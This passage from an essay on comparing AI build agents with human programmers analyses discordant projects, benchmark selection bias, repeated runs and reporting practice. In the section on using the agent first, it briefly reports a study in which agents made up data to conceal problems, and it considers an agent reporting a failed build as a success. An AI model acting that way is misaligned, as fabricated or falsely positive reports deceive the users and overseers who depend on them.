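In all three cases, the programmers seem to have settled on a plausible explanation and spent their time testing variations of it. Yu and colleagues draw a more general conclusion, crediting the Paddle build to the agent's parser, which searches a project's files more thoroughly than people do, and the DOOM build to knowledge the model acquired in training. Both explanations are reasonable. GPT-4o had probably seen the DOOM error before, since programmers have discussed the game's source code online since the 1990s.

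The cquery case is weaker evidence of a special ability. CXXCrafter can try another version of Ubuntu by changing one line of its Dockerfile. The programmers were also free to switch systems when a project required it, but they don't seem to have realized that this one did.

### What people built and the agent didn't

The paper doesn't list the 14 projects that only people built, and it mentions just one weakness. CXXCrafter makes more errors when it installs complicated dependencies "such as 'CUDA' for *OpenPose*". OpenPose detects the positions of people's bodies in images, and CUDA is NVIDIA's software for running programs on graphics processors. Installing CUDA takes many steps, and its version has to suit both the hardware and the project.

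The programmers built OpenPose. The paper implies that the agent failed on it, which would make it one of the 14. We don't know the names of the other 13 or why the agent failed on them.

Each of the agent's three wins has a detailed explanation, but its 14 losses have only a single example. Explaining the losses would be more useful to anyone trying to improve the agent, because people built all 14 projects. If CUDA caused most of the losses, a container with CUDA installed might fix many at once. Progress would probably depend on a better model if each loss had a different cause.

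### Different abilities or different luck

The two-by-two table records only one attempt per project by each side, so we can't tell whether either would get the same result again. CXXCrafter built one project fewer when Yu and colleagues doubled its limit to twenty rounds, so it failed to repeat at least one of its 75 builds. That build could be one of the three that people didn't complete.

Zhang and colleagues ran OSS-Build-Agent twice on the 148 Build-Bench projects. The first run built 81 projects and the second only about 68. Their pass@2 score implies that the two runs together built 88, so the second run built seven projects that the first missed, and failed to build about 20 that the first had built. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for this split, which would normally count as evidence that one agent is better than the other, even though both runs used the same agent.

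Luck could therefore easily explain the three projects that only CXXCrafter built. The programmers' overall lead is also less certain than a p-value of 0.013 suggests, because the test can't distinguish a better method from a bad run. Still, the lead is more likely real than not, because CXXCrafter's totals were steady at 75 and 74 and the conditions of the comparison probably favored the agent.

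Repeated runs would show which failures are permanent. METR runs an agent six times on each task for *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an online page that tracks how agents perform on software tasks. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 14 projects that only people built probably also include both permanent and occasional failures. Another run might be enough for the occasional ones, but the others would need a better agent or a person.

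Repeating the human side is harder, because each new attempt needs a new person, and the results can depend a good deal on who that is. *Trains but Doesn't Learn* (2026) tested agents and two engineers on adapting language models for customers. One engineer, working with an AI coding assistant, made errors of judgment in 7 of 120 checks (6%), and the other made them in 11 of 120 (9%). The best agent made them in 4 of 40 (10%), almost the same rate as the second engineer but well above the first. If the study had tested only one engineer, its conclusion would have depended on which one the researchers recruited.

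A pattern across many similar tasks would be better evidence that people and agents have different abilities than a few individual cases. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compares human and agent teams by type of challenge. The agents solved about 10 percentage points more of the forensics challenges, which often involve extracting evidence from damaged files with a series of simple tools. People did better at reverse engineering, or working out how a compiled program operates. The study concludes that people and AI have complementary strengths, which is plausible, although some categories contain very few challenges.

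One type of task can dominate the results. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) compares machine-learning methods designed by agents with the best human ones on six tasks. The agents matched or beat the human result in 10 of 72 experiments, but eight of those were on the same task, recognizing emotions in text. On three of the six tasks, no agent matched the human result.

People and agents may also have built the 72 projects they have in common in different ways. In *TerminalWorld* (2026), agents repeated tasks that people had recorded themselves doing at a command line. When an agent succeeded, the typical overlap between its set of commands and the person's was only 21%. Such differences could matter later for builds, because one working recipe might be much easier to maintain than another.

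### When a benchmark keeps only what people built

A benchmark that keeps only the projects people built excludes any projects that only an agent can build. The table shows how this filter and two others would change the Top100 results.

| Projects kept | Number | People | CXXCrafter | People's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 86.0% | 75.0% | 11.0 |
| Those people built | 86 | 100% | 83.7% | 16.3 |
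| Those the agent built | 75 | 96.0% | 100% | −4.0 |
| Those either side built | 89 | 96.6% | 84.3% | 12.4 |

Keeping only the projects that people built raises the agent's score from 75% to 83.7%, but it also widens the people's lead by five points. This filter removes the three projects that only the agent built, so the discordant projects split 14 to 0 in people's favor. McNemar's test then gives a p-value of 0.0001, about a hundred times smaller than before, although there is no new evidence. Keeping only the projects that the agent built would put the agent ahead instead.

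Build-Bench includes only projects that people could build. Its best agent built about 100 of the 148, so the human lead appears to be 32 percentage points. However, the benchmark's rules would have excluded cquery, Paddle and DOOM, because the programmers couldn't fix their compilation or linking errors.

Suppose the students failed to build 50 of the 237 excluded projects. If the best agent built those 50 at the same rate as CXXCrafter built the projects that the programmers failed to build (3 of 14), it would build about 11. The agent's score would then be 111 of 198 (56%) and the students' 148 of 198 (75%), so the gap would shrink from 32 points to 19.

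Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that agents can build some projects that people give up on. After their agent built hed by updating its outdated OpenCV code, they wrote that agents might be able to patch repositories that people consider impossible to compile. But the students also managed to build hed, and the benchmark would have left it out if they had given up.

CompileAgentBench also contains only projects that people built, and Hu and colleagues judge success by comparing the agent's files with the ones people produced. They couldn't have scored the agent on a project that nobody could build by hand, because they would have had no files to compare with the agent's. CompileAgent's best score, 96%, is a good measure of how much of the people's work the agent can reproduce, but it can't show whether the agent can build projects that people couldn't.

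### Using the agent first and people second

Together, people and CXXCrafter built 89 of the Top100 projects. The practical way to get all 89 is to run the agent on every project and give programmers the 25 it fails to build, of which they would build 14, based on the recorded results. Starting with the programmers and giving the agent the 14 projects they failed to build would produce the same 89 builds but save the programmers no time.

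Most of the benefit is therefore in labor. Compared with programmers working alone, the combination adds only three builds, but people attempt 25 projects instead of 100. The time saved depends on how long those 25 take, and Yu and colleagues give only the programmers' total of 153 hours. With hours for each project, we could add up the time for those 25 and see how long people spent on the 11 projects that nobody built. If a programmer typically spends four hours on each of those 11 before giving up, a team might do better to stop earlier.

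The figure of 89 also assumes that people would do just as well after the agent had failed. They might do better, because they could read its log and skip the fixes it had already tried, or worse, if the log led them to the wrong explanation. To measure this, an evaluator could give half the programmers the log and the other half only the source code.

The user must also be able to recognize the agent's failures. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compares people and agents on tasks such as data analysis and design. The agents were 88% faster and cost at least 90% less, but they did lower-quality work and sometimes made up data to conceal problems. If an agent reports a broken build as a success and the user doesn't notice, the project never reaches a programmer.

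Two imperfect attempts together usually succeed on more projects than either does alone, so the combined total doesn't by itself show that people and agents have different strengths. OSS-Build-Agent's second run added seven projects to its first, and its third added another nine. The gain was larger in *LLVM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on real problems in the LLVM compiler. Individual agents solved between 2.6% and 10.9% of the problems, but together they solved 36.2%. *LLVM-Bench* describes this as strong complementarity, meaning that the agents are good at different things. Confirming that would require showing that repeated runs of one agent together solve fewer problems than the same number of runs by different agents.

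The same control would help with builds. If a second run of CXXCrafter on its 25 failures built five of them, programmers would have only 20 left to build. An evaluator should compare running the agent once before people take over with running it twice, and count the money and hours for both.

People and agents can also work on a build together from the start. In *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026), 20 experts with help from agents clearly outperformed agents working alone on office tasks. The comparison doesn't show how much the agents helped, because it didn't include experts working without them.

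### Reporting the comparison project by project

Few evaluators publish results in enough detail for this kind of analysis. METR found that most public benchmark scores are just overall percentages, although it releases the raw data for its own time horizons. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should routinely publish results for every test question. To show that this is practical, the project behind the paper collected more than 10 million model responses to over 160,000 questions in one database. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for human results in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* and provide a reporting checklist.

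For software builds, the following steps would be enough:

1. Publish the record of every attempt, by people as well as by the agent, with the same project names throughout so that readers can match the two sides.

2. Repeat both sides. Five agent runs and three engineers per project would be a good start. For each project, subtract one side's success rate from the other's. If the agent built Paddle in four of five runs and one of three engineers built it, the difference is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. The average over all projects is the overall gap, and the standard deviation of the differences divided by √*n* is its standard error. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest detectable gap between two models from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

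3. Report the two-by-two table, the gap and its 95% interval as well as the p-value. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also recommends publishing the correlation between the two sides' scores. With single attempts, use the exact test, but don't expect much from it when there are few discordant projects. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) skips the test when there are fewer than five discordant items, and even a split of 5 to 0 gives a p-value of only 0.06. If several agents are involved, adjust for the number of comparisons. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), which compares five models in pairs, uses Holm's method for this.

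4. Investigate every discordant project, including the ones the agent lost. Check the successful build again, find the cause of the other side's failure, and then run new attempts on both sides. Leave the original attempts out of this second count, because they are the reason the project was selected. If five new agent runs all succeed and three new engineers all fail, luck is an unlikely explanation. With eight attempts and three failures, the chance that all three failures would fall to the engineers is 1 in 56. An evaluator who checks many projects this way should still expect an occasional false alarm.

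5. Keep the projects that nobody built. Exclude a project before the first attempt if it is for another operating system or contains nothing to build, but not because people failed on it. Scores that leave out the failures can appear next to the full results with a clear label. The 11 projects that neither CXXCrafter nor the programmers could build would make a good test for a newer agent.
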